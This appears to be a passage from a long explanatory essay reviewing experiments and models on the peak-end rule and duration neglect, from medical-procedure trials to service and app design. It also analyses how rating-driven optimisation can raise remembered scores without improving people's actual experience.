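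Hetou, Halstuch and colleagues (2021), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Modified Cystoscopy Technique*, studied patients having their first cystoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bladder through a thin tube. In the extended version of the procedure, the doctor left the tube in the bladder for two minutes without moving it.

Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did something similar with cervical screening in *Adding a nonpainful end to reduce pain recollection of Pap smear*. In a Pap smear, a clinician opens the vagina with a speculum and collects cells from the cervix. According to *How to reduce pain recollection* (2023), an online summary of the trial, the operator kept the speculum still for 15 seconds before removing it, and a privacy curtain kept the women from noticing the change.

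| Procedure | Patients analyzed | Added ending | Remembered, standard | Remembered, extended | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy (discomfort, 0–10) | 682 | up to 3 min | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.006 |
| Exercise test (breathlessness, 0–10) | 92 | 2 min | 5.73 | 5.51 | 0.52 |
| Cystoscopy (pain, visual analogue scale) | 82 | 2 min | 23.20 | 11.97 | 0.039 |
| Cervical screening (pain, 0–10) | 266 | 15 s | 3.12 | 2.12 | <0.001 |

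The breathlessness trial is the only one of the four in which the ending made no detectable difference. The easier pedaling reduced breathlessness as intended, with the extended group rating theirs at 5.57 when they finished, compared with 6.53 in the group that stopped at the peak. But half an hour later, the two groups remembered nearly the same breathlessness.

This null result is weaker evidence against the peak-end rule than it looks. The formula predicts remembered scores of about 6.5 and 6.0, but Elmberg and Ekström had planned the trial to detect a difference of a full point. The observed difference was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.90, which easily includes the predicted half point.

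A second analysis fits the rule less well. Among the 47 people who did the extra pedaling, peak breathlessness alone explained 43% of the variation in what they remembered, and adding the final rating did not improve on this. The regression gave the peak a weight of 0.75 and the end a weight of −0.07 (confidence interval −0.39 to 0.25), whereas both weights are 0.5 in the formula. The end therefore counted for less than the formula requires, at least in this small group.

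Elmberg and Ekström suggest that two minutes of easier pedaling may have been too short to change the memory. Both groups also had a recovery period of about ten minutes after they stopped, so the last minute of pedaling may not have felt like the end of the test. Some people may also have taken the question, "How breathless were you during the exercise test?", to be about the worst moment.

In the cystoscopy trial, the two quiet minutes roughly halved the average pain score, and average anxiety fell from 2.09 to 0.88. The effect was far larger than in the colonoscopy trial, but the cystoscopy trial had about an eighth as many patients, and its pain result was only just significant. Hetou had also presented preliminary results from 54 patients in a thesis. If those results influenced how long recruitment continued, the P-value would understate the role of chance. There is also a simpler explanation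 than the peak-end rule. Patients filled in the questionnaire after the tube came out, so the extended group had at least two more minutes for any soreness from the insertion to fade.

The cervical-screening trial is more convincing. Women in the extended group remembered one point less pain on the 0–10 scale, about half a standard deviation, and still remembered less a year later. They also said they were more willing to have further tests. The added 15 seconds were meant to be painless, so they should not have changed the total pain. This makes the result less paradoxical than the cold-water choice, because the women did not prefer an examination that hurt more.

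The ending may not have caused all of the improvement. In a commentary on the trial, *Adverse effects of painful diagnostic tests*, Evers (2023) points out that expectations, earlier experiences and the words that staff use can all change how much a procedure hurts. Randomization should balance the women's expectations and histories across the two groups, but staff who know which group a woman is in may still treat the groups differently. The trial's registration, National Taiwan University's *Ameliorating the Obstacle of Pap Smear*, lists it as single-blind, and the operators had to know when to hold the speculum still. Unless they learned each woman's group only at the end of the procedure, as in the colonoscopy trial, they may have been gentler throughout with the extended group.

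As of March 2026, National Taiwan University Hospital was recruiting 248 women at five sites for a follow-up trial of whether the modified smear increases participation in screening. Under the registered plan, *Ameliorated Pap Tests and Cervical Cancer Screening Participation*, the women will rate their pain every five seconds during the test and again from memory three months later. The live ratings should show whether the two groups feel the same pain up to the added step. The trial is less likely to settle the effect on participation. With about 124 women in each group and a participation rate near one half, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 percentage points or more, which is over three times the gap in the colonoscopy trial.

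## How far the average, the duration and the delay also matter

In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, patients' average pain predicted what they remembered at least as well as their peak and final pain did. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, by Balca Alaybek and her colleagues, combined 174 effect sizes from other research on how people judge an experience once it is over. The peak-end score correlated with those judgments at 0.581 (95% confidence interval, 0.487 to 0.661) and accounted for about a third of the variation in them. The plain average of the whole experience did about equally well.

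In the meta-analysis, the peak-end score predicted judgments better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend over time or the amount of variation. The length of the experience had almost no effect. These results support duration neglect more clearly than they support the peak-end formula, because an average also ignores length.

The peak-end rule gives no weight to a moment that is neither the most intense nor the last, while averaging gives every moment the same weight. Rearranging the same moments could therefore change the rating of someone who follows the peak-end rule, but not the rating of someone who averages.

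### Why the two scores are hard to tell apart

Suppose three patients report pain of 2-3-4-3, 4-5-6-5 and 6-7-8-7. Their averages are 3, 5 and 7, and their peak-end scores are 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5. The two scores correlate perfectly, so nobody could tell from these patients' later ratings whether memory follows the average or the peak-end score.

In real data, the peak-end rule and simple averaging come close to giving the same results. Some people feel more pain than others throughout a procedure, or use higher numbers to describe it, and a feeling at one moment tends to carry over into the next. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) cites a result by Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008) that the two rules coincide if people differ in this way and feelings persist. To separate the rules, researchers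 need experiences on which they disagree. A steady 6-6-6-6 has a higher average than 2-2-2-8 (6 against 3.5) but a lower peak-end score (6 against 8), though ordinary experiences rarely differ this clearly.

In *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014) played eleven complete songs to 54 psychology students, who moved a slider to show how intense their emotions were from moment to moment. After the last song, the students heard a 20-second reminder of each one and rated its overall emotional intensity. The average of the slider readings correlated with these ratings at 0.805 and the peak-end score at 0.784. But the average and the peak-end score correlated with each other at 0.897, which makes their effects hard to separate.

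We can calculate from those three correlations how much each score adds to the other. The average alone accounts for about 65% of the variation in the overall ratings, and adding the peak-end score raises this to about 67%. The peak-end score alone accounts for 61%, and adding the average raises this to the same 67%. Schäfer and colleagues ran a regression that also included two other features of the songs, and found a weight of 0.59 for the average and 0.26 for the peak-end score. They conclude that listeners keep something like a running average in which the standout moments count extra. That fits the results, although the 20-second reminders may have strengthened the link between the average and the overall ratings, because the researchers picked excerpts that were representative of each song.

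The songs lasted from three to nearly eight minutes, a wide enough range that length could have affected the ratings. But intensity summed over the whole song predicted the ratings less well (0.736) than average intensity did.

The average also has a statistical advantage unrelated to memory. Any single slider reading contains some error, perhaps because the listener was slow to move the slider, and these errors tend to cancel out over a whole song. The average could therefore predict later ratings slightly better than the peak and the end, even if people judged by those two moments. A narrow lead for the average, as in the music experiment, is weak evidence that people judge by the average.

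When people fill in a questionnaire after an experience, one general impression can also color every answer they give in that sitting, as Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) warn in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. They surveyed 324 outpatients in Xinjiang, China, a few minutes after their consultations. The patients' trust in the doctor correlated with their ratings of the end of the visit (0.861), the consultation process (0.839) and its high points (0.830). These correlations are too similar for the survey to show that the ending mattered most.

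### Pictures, days, holidays and a virtual-reality film

The case for averaging is stronger when the average predicts people's overall ratings clearly better than the peak-end formula, or when endings seem not to matter at all. Lim and colleagues asked 66 young men to rate the attractiveness of women in several hundred photographs, twice, a week apart. On a later day, the men saw four or seven of the photographs in a row, for 1.3 seconds each, and rated their overall satisfaction with the set. The average of a man's earlier ratings predicted his satisfaction better than the peak-end formula did, though the peak and the end each had some predictive power.

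The average fitted the ratings less well when the sequences were long. Models in which older pictures dropped out or faded then fitted better than a model that used every picture, and the rate of fading was related to each man's performance on a memory test. Lim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which the peak-end pattern disappeared when people followed a sequence without distraction. Perhaps people average a sequence if they can keep all of it in mind, and otherwise rely on a few moments.

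Endings don't seem to matter much in judgments of a whole day, even though nobody can keep a whole day in mind. Li and colleagues report that Miron-Shatz (2009) studied days in three national samples with the day reconstruction method, in which people list the episodes of the previous day with their lengths and feelings. The best predictor of how people judged the day was their average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted. They largely ignored the end of the day, and peaks mattered mainly when they made comparisons.

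Two pleasant hours with friends counted for more than ten pleasant minutes, which fits poorly with the idea that memory keeps a few snapshots without their lengths. This does not show that people would take the length of a whole experience into account, since one day is about as long as another. The end of the day may have had so little influence because the last episode before bed might be washing the dishes, which few people would think of as how the day turned out. Fredrickson's experiment with pairs of strangers suggested that the last moment counts when people take it to be an ending.

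Longer experiences follow a similar pattern. According to Li and colleagues, Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) found that, for holidays of 2 to 16 days, the average over 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people recalled being, both immediately afterwards and a month later. Schäfer and colleagues note that the travelers remembered the high and low points no better than other moments. Duration neglect can also occur without the peak-end rule. Lim and colleagues describe a study of meals by Rode and colleagues in which people neglected duration and preferred meals that got better as they went along, but showed no peak-end effect.

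In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) studied an experience that was pleasant at first and then became unpleasant. Their 40 students watched a 14-minute virtual-reality film from the viewpoint of an android that two scientists have just brought to life. The scientists are delighted, but then one kills the other and shuts down the android. Afterwards, the students retold the story and rated their overall feeling from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), with 5 as neutral. They then rated how they had felt during each part they had retold.

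The most positive part of the film alone accounted for 42% of the variation in these immediate overall ratings, compared with 29% for the average. Neither the final part nor the combination of peak and end was a statistically significant predictor. The students' overall ratings averaged 5.9, even though the film's final part averaged only 3.8.

The peak-end formula also doesn't specify which moment is the peak when people have mixed feelings. On average, the students rated the best part of the film 7.3 and the worst part 2.4. The peak-end score is 5.5 if the best part is the peak and 3.1 if the worst part is. The worst part was slightly further from neutral, so it was arguably the most intense moment, but it did not predict the overall ratings. The early experiments avoided this ambiguity because people in them felt either good or bad throughout.

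Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the rule does not generalize to experiences closer to everyday life. One film and 40 students are too little evidence for that conclusion, particularly since the students rated the moments from memory. They also gave their overall verdict first, which may have influenced how they rated the parts. The finding about days came from three national samples and is better evidence that the rule has limits.

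### Whether endings matter because they are endings

An ending can predict a rating even if people give it no extra weight, because it is part of the average and usually resembles the moments just before it. To show that people do give endings extra weight, researchers have to hold the rest of the experience constant and find that the ending still predicts the rating. This is difficult because an experience with a better ending has usually also improved over time.

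In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) varied how the intensity of pain changed during an experience. Twenty volunteers felt a heated probe on the forearm for 10 or 14 seconds while its temperature stayed constant or changed between 45 °C and 48 °C, and rated the overall pain after each trial. A second experiment used pressure instead of heat. In both, the ratings depended mainly on the final intensity and the trend in intensity over the second half of the trial.

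In *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) played people annoying noises that grew louder, grew quieter, did both or stayed the same, and asked how annoying each one had been overall. The peak, the end and the length of the noises accounted for 63% of the variation in a typical listener's ratings, while the average loudness, the trend at the end and the length accounted for 61%. With figures this close, it is hard to tell whether people were judging by the worst and last moments or averaging and giving credit for improvement.

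Someone designing a medical procedure may not need to know whether people remember an experience by its peak and end or by its average, because a gentler final stretch helps in either case. The answer matters more to someone deciding how to spend a fixed amount of effort, because if people average, improving the last five minutes of an hour helps no more than improving any other five minutes.

### The dispute over duration

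Ariely and Loewenstein designed their experiments to find out when people take length into account. They suspected that people often ignore length when they rate an experience because of what they think the question is asking. Suppose a colleague planning a vacation asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was. If you say "wonderful" because you spent two weeks there and each day was slightly better than average, you will mislead your colleague, who wants to know what being there is like and will decide separately how long to stay.

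Asking about "total pain" does not solve the problem, because few people have ever added up pain over time. Ariely and Loewenstein compare it to asking for the total volume of a rock concert. They also calculate that if people rated each day by its contribution to a lifetime total, and a perfect 90-year life scored 100, a perfect day would score about 0.003.

They also argue that people judge things differently when they can compare them. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee, participants said what salary they would offer two programmers, one with better grades and the other with more experience in the relevant language. Those who saw both candidates side by side offered more to the experienced one, but those who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades. It is hard to tell whether someone has a lot of programming experience without a comparison, and the same may be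 true of whether 15 seconds of noise is long. Ratings can also hide length because people judge an experience against others of its kind, such as a commute against other commutes or a two-week vacation against other vacations, so some of the difference in length is lost before they choose a number.

To test these ideas, Ariely and Loewenstein played the same 27 noises, lasting 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds, to four groups. The first group rated each noise by itself. The second named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. The third rated each noise against a standard 15-second noise they had learned beforehand, and the fourth chose whether they would rather hear the new noise or the standard one. The table gives the weight of each feature, which is the number of standard deviations a response moved when that feature changed by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

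| Response | Peak | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of each noise by itself | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Payment to hear it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rating against the standard noise | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Choice between it and the standard | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A noise's length counted for more than twice as much when people named a price, compared noises or chose between them as when they rated each noise by itself. The weights depend on the range of lengths and loudness the researchers picked, so 0.33 is not a fixed measure of how much people care about time. The comparison between groups is more informative because all four groups heard the same noises.

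Kahneman objected that the design made duration neglect almost impossible to find. Participants heard many sounds of different lengths, as in his own noise experiments, which draws attention to length in a way that judging one event at a time does not.

Ariely and Loewenstein replied that their participants did hear the noises one at a time, that the noises also varied in pattern, and that the group that named a price never made an explicit comparison. They added that much of everyday life involves repeated trade-offs with time, such as choosing a route home or deciding when to shop to avoid the lines.

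Kahneman's objection explains why length had some effect in every group, but not why the effect was so much larger in three of the four, since all of them heard the same set of noises. A difference in population is unlikely to be the reason, because the people who rated noises individually and the people who chose between them were students at the same university. The price group is a little harder to interpret, because people are used to being paid by the hour and a question about payment may remind them of time.

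The evidence for duration neglect in choices is thin. Kahneman offered data from the 1996 colonoscopy study, in which 89 patients said a month later whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in the future. Their answers had a correlation of 0.01 with how long the procedure had lasted. But Ariely and colleagues also record the objections that the peak-end average explained less than 4% of the variation in the same answers, that most patients had taken drugs that can distort the sense of time, and that few would have known what the X-ray was like. Because the peak-end average barely predicted the answers either, the lack of correlation with duration is not very informative.

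People do weigh length when they can see it before they choose. Ariely and Loewenstein cite experiments in which people demanded more money for longer exposure to cold water or loud noise. Simply drawing attention to length also makes a difference. When Rinot and Zakay asked people to estimate how long an annoying sound had lasted as well as how annoying it was, the ratings became more sensitive to length.

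Duration may not be the only thing people neglect when they judge from memory. Ariely and Loewenstein imagine showing people a series of unpleasant pictures, each with a stated payment for looking at it, and then asking them to choose between the pictures from memory. They expect that people would show "money neglect" because the pictures would be so much more vivid than the payments.

Both sides came to largely agree about the psychology. Kahneman wrote that he now gave more weight to attention and conversational norms, and Ariely and Loewenstein said they were more confident that people represent experiences by selected moments. They still disagreed about how often life resembles either kind of experiment, and all three thought further studies could not easily settle that question. A typical customer survey is closer to the first row of the table, because the customer rates one stay or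 one meal without comparing it to a longer or shorter one.

### Pain that changes and lengths that people know

Duration also seems to matter more when the feeling changes. In Ariely's heat experiment, duration made little difference to ratings of constant heat but did affect ratings when the temperature changed. Ariely and Loewenstein found the same in three of their four groups. Ariely, who had been a burn patient, also asked how quickly dressings should be removed, and these results complicate the answer. Of 18 staff he surveyed at a burn center, 89% thought that tearing dressings off quickly, with more intense pain for less time, left patients remembering less pain. If memory ignored duration altogether and followed the peak, they would be wrong. But the pain of removing a dressing is not constant, so the extra time a slower removal takes might also add to the pain patients remember.

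The other factor is whether people know how long the experience lasted and what length is normal. Ariely and colleagues agree that for commuting or labor pain, length may be the most important thing people remember. Ariely and Loewenstein add prison sentences and waiting in line, where asking how bad the wait was is nearly the same as asking how long it was. Even a familiar length won't affect every judgment. In the survey by Li and colleagues, waiting time had no detectable relationship with trust or the other ratings, perhaps because patients did not blame their doctor for a long wait.

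People can give little weight even to length of life, which is about as familiar as any duration. In a study by Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), readers found a fictitious life less desirable when it included five additional, mildly pleasant years. It is known as the James Dean study, after the film actor who died at 24. The result could reflect either the peak-end rule or averaging, since the extra years lower the average as well as the ending. The readers were also judging a description of someone else's life, which is more like the lists of discomfort ratings in the earliest experiments than an experience of their own.

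### How long after the experience people judge it

Most experiments collect the overall rating within minutes, but people often make decisions based on memory much later, for example when they book the next summer's vacation. Strijbosch and colleagues report that in a study of vacationers by Geng and colleagues (2013), the peak, the end and their combination predicted how people remembered the vacation one day and three weeks after it ended, but not after seven weeks. Li and colleagues' explanation is that people rely more on general knowledge about an event as the details fade. Someone who no longer remembers particular days may answer from the belief that beach vacations are enjoyable.

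If that is right, the average should lose its predictive power too, because a general belief about vacations does not depend on how this one went from day to day. In the virtual-reality study, however, the average appears to have gained predictive power. When the students returned about a week later, the film's average rating accounted for 46% of the variation in their new overall ratings, up from 29%, while the share for the most positive part fell from 42% to 24%. Strijbosch and colleagues take this to mean that the peak-end rule loses its power over time.

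A simpler explanation is that, between the two overall ratings, the students had rated every part of the film separately and watched it again with the experimenter to mark where each part began and ended. That exercise would make a judgment more like an average, with or without a week's delay. Strijbosch and colleagues acknowledge that the extra processing may have affected the comparison. The sample was also small. With 40 people, the correlation behind the 46% could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.82, and the one behind the 24% from about 0.21 to 0.70.

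Women in the Taiwanese cervical-screening trial who had the gentler ending still remembered less pain a year later. This is consistent with the vacation study. A woman may forget how each moment of the examination felt but remember the overall judgment she formed at the time, which the ending would have influenced. It is also easier to detect a difference between two randomized groups than to predict each vacationer's rating many weeks later.

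Li and colleagues point out that field studies of patients' experiences usually collect a single rating without stating how long after the visit they collected it. If one hospital sends a questionnaire on the day of discharge and another sends the same one two months later, they may be measuring different things.

### Where the rule predicts well

Alaybek and colleagues describe the peak-end effect as robust across the conditions they examined. This is compatible with the findings on days and holidays, because the peak and the end can correlate strongly with remembered experience in every setting while the average predicts it as well or better in some. It is more useful to ask when the peak and the end add information that the average lacks.

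Li and colleagues suggest that the rule's advantage over averaging grows with the intensity of the feelings and with how clearly the experience divides into parts. This fits the evidence from painful procedures, which have sharp peaks and a clear end. The experience does not seem to need to be short, since Strijbosch and colleagues list a study of childbirth among those that support the rule. The rule is less reliable for pleasant experiences. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because bad feelings are more likely to produce a distinct extreme and because pleasant occasions tend to trail off instead of stopping.

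The peak-end rule works better when the feelings are of one kind, so that the peak is clear, and when the person rates the experience soon afterwards, on its own, with no particular reason to think about its length. A patient who rates a painful ten-minute examination on the way out meets all of these conditions. A traveler who looks back in January on two mixed weeks in August meets almost none of them, and the average day, or a general opinion of the place, is likely to predict that traveler's rating better than the last evening does.

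## How a remembered rating can rise while the experience does not

A survey that customers fill in on their way out meets most of the conditions under which the peak and the end predict ratings well. Simple arithmetic shows how far a business could raise those ratings without customers having a better time.

The table compares four versions of a hypothetical spa's ten-minute massage. Each minute has a moment utility from 0 (neutral) to 10 (as pleasant as possible).

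| Massage | Total utility | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes at 5 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Eight minutes at 0, two at 10 (one of them the last) | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Nine minutes at 0, the last at 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten minutes at 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The massage with two good minutes contains less than half the pleasure of the steady one but gets twice the score. A massage with only one good minute would get the same score if that minute came last, because it would be both the peak and the end. A perfect massage also scores 10, so a score of 10 can mean a total of 10 points of pleasure or 100.

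Real customers probably give some weight to the average as well. If the average has weight w and the peak-end score has weight 1 − w, the steady massage scores 5 for any w, because its average and peak-end score are both 5. The massage with two good minutes scores 2w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 8w, which is higher than 5 when w is below 62.5%. With equal weights, it scores 6.

In the music experiment by Schäfer and colleagues, the average had about 70% of the combined weight, which would put the steady massage slightly ahead. But those weights apply to standardized scores, so they don't transfer exactly. The threshold also depends on how good the steady massage is. If every minute of it felt like an 8, a rater who gave the average just over 25% of the weight would prefer it.

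### Why trial and error is enough

The best experience and the best-rated one can differ because the spa's effort is limited. With unlimited effort, it would make every minute a 10, which would maximize both. Suppose it takes the same effort to improve any minute by one point, and customers weigh the average and the peak-end score equally. Starting from the steady massage, raising the last minute from 5 to 6 raises the rating by 0.55. Raising the last minute again, to 7, adds another 0.55, while raising one of the other minutes to 6 instead adds only 0.05, even though both changes add one point of pleasure.

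The spa doesn't need to know any of this if it tries small changes and keeps the ones that customers rate higher. Random variation between customers makes the bias worse because it makes small effects hard to detect. In the colonoscopy trial, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If massage ratings vary as much, the spa needs about 330 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.55 points, and about 40,000 per version to detect a change of 0.05.

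A spa that surveys a few hundred people will therefore notice that a better last minute helps, but not that a slightly worse fourth minute hurts. If it also adopts any cheaper version that seems to make no difference, the first nine minutes will gradually get worse. Cutting all nine to zero would lower the rating by 2.25 points. The spa would easily see that drop if it compared the last version with the first, but not if it compared each version with the one before it. The same could happen with a program that tests versions automatically, and AI systems trained on people's ratings learn by similar trial and error.

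### Adding a milder ending

The cold-water experiment suggests that making a painful episode longer can make it seem better in memory. Suppose an episode has peak pain P and ends at pain level E, and someone adds d minutes of pain at a level e lower than E. The peak stays the same and the ending becomes e.

- Remembered pain falls from (P + E)/2 to (P + e)/2, a drop of (E − e)/2.
- Total pain rises by e × d.

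Adding pain milder than the previous ending lowers the peak-end score by an amount that does not depend on how long the added pain lasts. For the patient whose pain goes 2-5-8 over fifteen minutes, more pain at level 4 lowers the score equally whether it lasts five minutes or an hour, but the hour adds twelve times as much pain.

For pleasant experiences, the effect is reversed. A quiet rest with a cup of tea after the massage adds to the customer's total pleasure, but it lowers the rating if the customer counts it as the ending. A spa that went only by ratings would therefore send customers home right after the massage.

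People who judge by a plain average can make the same mistake under a slightly different condition. Adding pain lowers the average whenever the added pain is milder than the average so far, regardless of how the last moment felt. After pain levels of 2-5-8, which average 5, adding a moment at level 6 lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 7 but raises the average to 5.25. After 8-5-2, which also averages 5, adding a moment at level 4 raises the peak-end score from 5 to 6 but lowers the average to 4.75.

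If people remember an episode by its average pain, making the mild pain last longer improves the memory further. Adding an hour at level 1 to the fifteen minutes of 2-5-8 lowers the average from 5 to 1.8, while total pain rises from 75 to 135. So even if people average, as some experiments suggest, rather than follow the peak-end rule, their ratings can still be manipulated this way.

Adding pain to an experience can never lower its total pain, but calculating that total requires a record of the pain at each moment, which a survey at the end does not provide.

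The same pattern appears in mental work. *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Finn in which people learned a short list of difficult English-Spanish word pairs and a longer list that had the same number of equally difficult pairs, followed by some easier ones. People preferred to repeat the longer list and remembered it as less difficult and less uncomfortable.

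Hsu and colleagues had 401 people at a Canadian university add pairs of numbers at a fixed pace, randomly assigning them to between five and nine blocks of about a minute each. Participants rated their discomfort after each block and, a few minutes after finishing, their "total amount" of discomfort. The final rating correlated at 0.86 with their average discomfort, 0.84 with the peak, 0.76 with the end and −0.03 with the number of blocks. People who had done nine blocks reported about as much "total" discomfort as people who had done five. The experiment can't show whether they were averaging their discomfort or remembering a few moments.

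But a gentler ending might not make people much more willing to return. Discomfort at the end correlated at only −0.24 with willingness to do another such task, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in willingness.

### When a better ending is a real improvement

Some changes to an ending help the patient, while others only improve the remembered rating. The next table applies four changes to the patient whose pain goes 2-5-8, where each number covers five minutes.

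| Change | Pain ratings | Total pain | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2-5-8 | 75 | 8 |
| Stronger painkiller for the last five minutes | 2-5-4 | 55 | 4.5 |
| Five painless minutes added | 2-5-8-0 | 75 | 4 |
| Five milder minutes added | 2-5-8-4 | 95 | 6 |
| First ten minutes made painless | 0-0-8 | 40 | 8 |

The stronger painkiller is a real improvement because the patient both feels and remembers less pain. The painless minutes take a little extra time and improve the memory without changing the pain, which is what the added 15 seconds in the cervical-screening trial were meant to do. The minutes of milder pain also improve the memory, but they add to the pain the patient feels.

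Making the first ten minutes painless removes more pain than any of the other three changes, but it is the only one that leaves the score unchanged. If a clinic can make only one change and chooses by the ratings, it will add five painless minutes, which does not reduce the pain. The added minutes are harmless in themselves, but they take the place of a much larger improvement.

A patient who remembers an episode as milder may worry less about the next appointment or be more willing to attend it, and these benefits could outweigh a few minutes of mild discomfort. But the clinic would have to measure them, because a higher rating on the day shows only that the memory is better.

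### Designing services for the memory

Researchers in operations management have worked out how a business should schedule its activities to maximize customers' satisfaction afterwards. *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay* (Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels, 2016) assumes that customers get used to whatever level of service they receive and gradually forget earlier moments. Das Gupta's doctoral dissertation on the same problem, *The Design of Experiential Service Processes*, states the objective as maximizing customers' "total remembered utility".

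The equations appear in a later paper that extends the model, Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*. They have three parts:

- The customer has a reference level b, which moves toward the current service level u at a rate α, so db/dt = α(u − b).
- The feeling at each moment is the difference, u − b.
- Remembered utility is the sum of these feelings over time, each multiplied by e^(−ωx), where x is the time left until the end and ω is the rate of forgetting.

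These equations imply that a brief improvement in the service x hours before the end changes remembered utility in proportion to (ωe^(−ωx) − αe^(−αx))/(ω − α). The same improvement changes the total of the feelings, with no forgetting, in proportion to e^(−αx). The table uses α = 0.3 and ω = 0.4, from one of the numerical examples in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, and treats the time unit as an hour.

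| Time of the improvement | Effect on total feeling | Effect on remembered utility |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 hour before | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 2 hours before | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 hours before | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| 4 hours before | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 6 hours before | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| 8 hours before | 0.09 | −0.11 |

An improvement always increases the customer's total enjoyment, but one that comes more than about 2.9 hours before the end makes the memory worse. On an eight-hour tour, an excellent breakfast stop raises what the guests are used to, so the next few hours feel a little disappointing. By the end of the day, they have mostly forgotten the breakfast and remember the disappointment better.

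This explains Das Gupta and colleagues' advice. For a short experience, they recommend a crescendo, with most of the time spent on the best activities, which seems unlikely to leave customers worse off. For a long one, they recommend a U-shaped order, with good activities at the start and end but most of the time spent on those with the lowest service level, so that the ending feels like a large improvement. The dissertation also considers a business that can choose how good to make each activity, and finds that it should make activities better toward the end than near the beginning.

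In this model, the best activity always belongs at the beginning or the end, but real programs often put it in between. At the 1993 Super Bowl, for example, Michael Jackson sang "Billie Jean", one of his most popular songs, second out of five. Li and colleagues show that such a placement can be the best choice if people forget the best activity more slowly than the rest. The best schedule then also has a low point right before or after the peak. A low point before it makes the peak a pleasant surprise, and a low point after it lowers what the customer is used to, so the rest seems better.

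Li and colleagues also let the business choose which activities to include. The best package may combine the most and least enjoyable activities and leave out those in the middle. The customer then gets a poor activity instead of a middling one they would have enjoyed more, because the contrast improves the memory.

These are mathematical results, so they hold only if customers adapt and forget as the equations assume. Das Gupta checked the model's predictions against published experiments, and found that a schedule designed for the average customer still works well when customers differ in how fast they adapt and forget. But the advice to spend most of the time on the weakest activities is for long experiences, and people seem to judge whole days and holidays mainly by how good they were on average. A customer who does that would give a tour full of weak activities a low rating.

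### Redesigning the last two screens of an app

Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, tried to raise people's ratings by improving only the peak and the end. They used MaiMemo, a Chinese vocabulary app in which students learn a set of words, see a page congratulating them on finishing, and then check in for the day.

Their first experiment looked for the point at which students felt best. Thirty-two students learned either four or eight words, which took about 60 or 115 seconds on average. The two groups' overall ratings did not differ detectably (7.00 and 6.69 out of 9). Overall ratings correlated at 0.76 with the peak-end score but only 0.31 with the average across pages. Of the 16 students who learned eight words, six felt best on the completion page, and no more than two felt best on any other page.

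In the second experiment, 56 students learned eight words. Xie and Li added brighter colors and cartoon-like graphics to the completion page, the check-in page, both, or neither, and did not change the learning pages. Afterwards, the students watched a recording of their session, rated each page, and then rated the whole experience on a scale from −4 to 4.

The page ratings allow a rough check of the peak-end formula. The redesign raised the completion page's average rating from 2.06 to 3.35 and the check-in page's from 1.68 to 2.82. The predictions in the table assume that one of these two pages was the peak.

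| Pages redesigned | Peak-end prediction | Overall rating | Words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.87 | 1.60 | 87.6% |
| Completion page | 2.51 | 2.60 | 91.4% |
| Check-in page | 2.82 | 2.69 | 89.9% |
| Both | 3.09 | 2.87 | 95.6% |

The predictions are within 0.3 points of the actual ratings in all four groups. Redesigning either page alone raised the overall rating by about a point, but redesigning both raised it by 1.27, much less than the sum of the separate gains. Xie and Li suggest that the ratings may have been close to a ceiling, or that people can only take in so many positive cues.

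The formula predicts a little under half of the shortfall. When only the check-in page improves, it becomes the most pleasant page as well as the last, so the formula counts it twice. When the completion page improves too, that page becomes the most pleasant, and the check-in page counts only once, as the last page.

The redesign did improve two short moments, since the students found the new pages more pleasant. Xie and Li conclude that working on a single key page can "substantially improve experience", but the overall rating they measured is a judgment made afterwards. Nothing in the experiment suggests that learning the words became more enjoyable. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each group had 14 students, and they rated the pages from a recording just before giving the overall rating.

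The students who saw both new pages recalled about 8 percentage points more words than those who saw neither, a difference that was just statistically significant (P = 0.041). This is odd because all the students had finished learning before they saw either page. A better mood may have helped them in the test, but the difference is only about two-thirds of a word out of eight, and Xie and Li did not measure the students' vocabulary beforehand.

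### Choosing the worse option again and again

A business could count how often customers return instead of using ratings, but people also decide from memory whether to return. In *Decision-making with distorted memory*, Mitsokapas and Harris (2021) model someone who repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two restaurants, and remembers only the best experience at each.

Each visit gives a random positive payoff from an exponential distribution, so small payoffs are common, large ones are rare, and there is no upper limit. In the main example, the average payoff is 0.5 at the worse restaurant and 1 at the better one. The odds of choosing one restaurant over the other are e^(D/T), where D is the best payoff remembered from the first minus the best remembered from the second, and T is the amount of noise, or how much chance affects the decision. If the person has never visited a restaurant,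 its best remembered payoff counts as 0.

Suppose the person starts at the worse restaurant and has an average meal there, worth 0.5. The odds of going back are about 55 to 1 with little noise (T = 1/8), but only 2.7 to 1 with more noise (T = 1/2).

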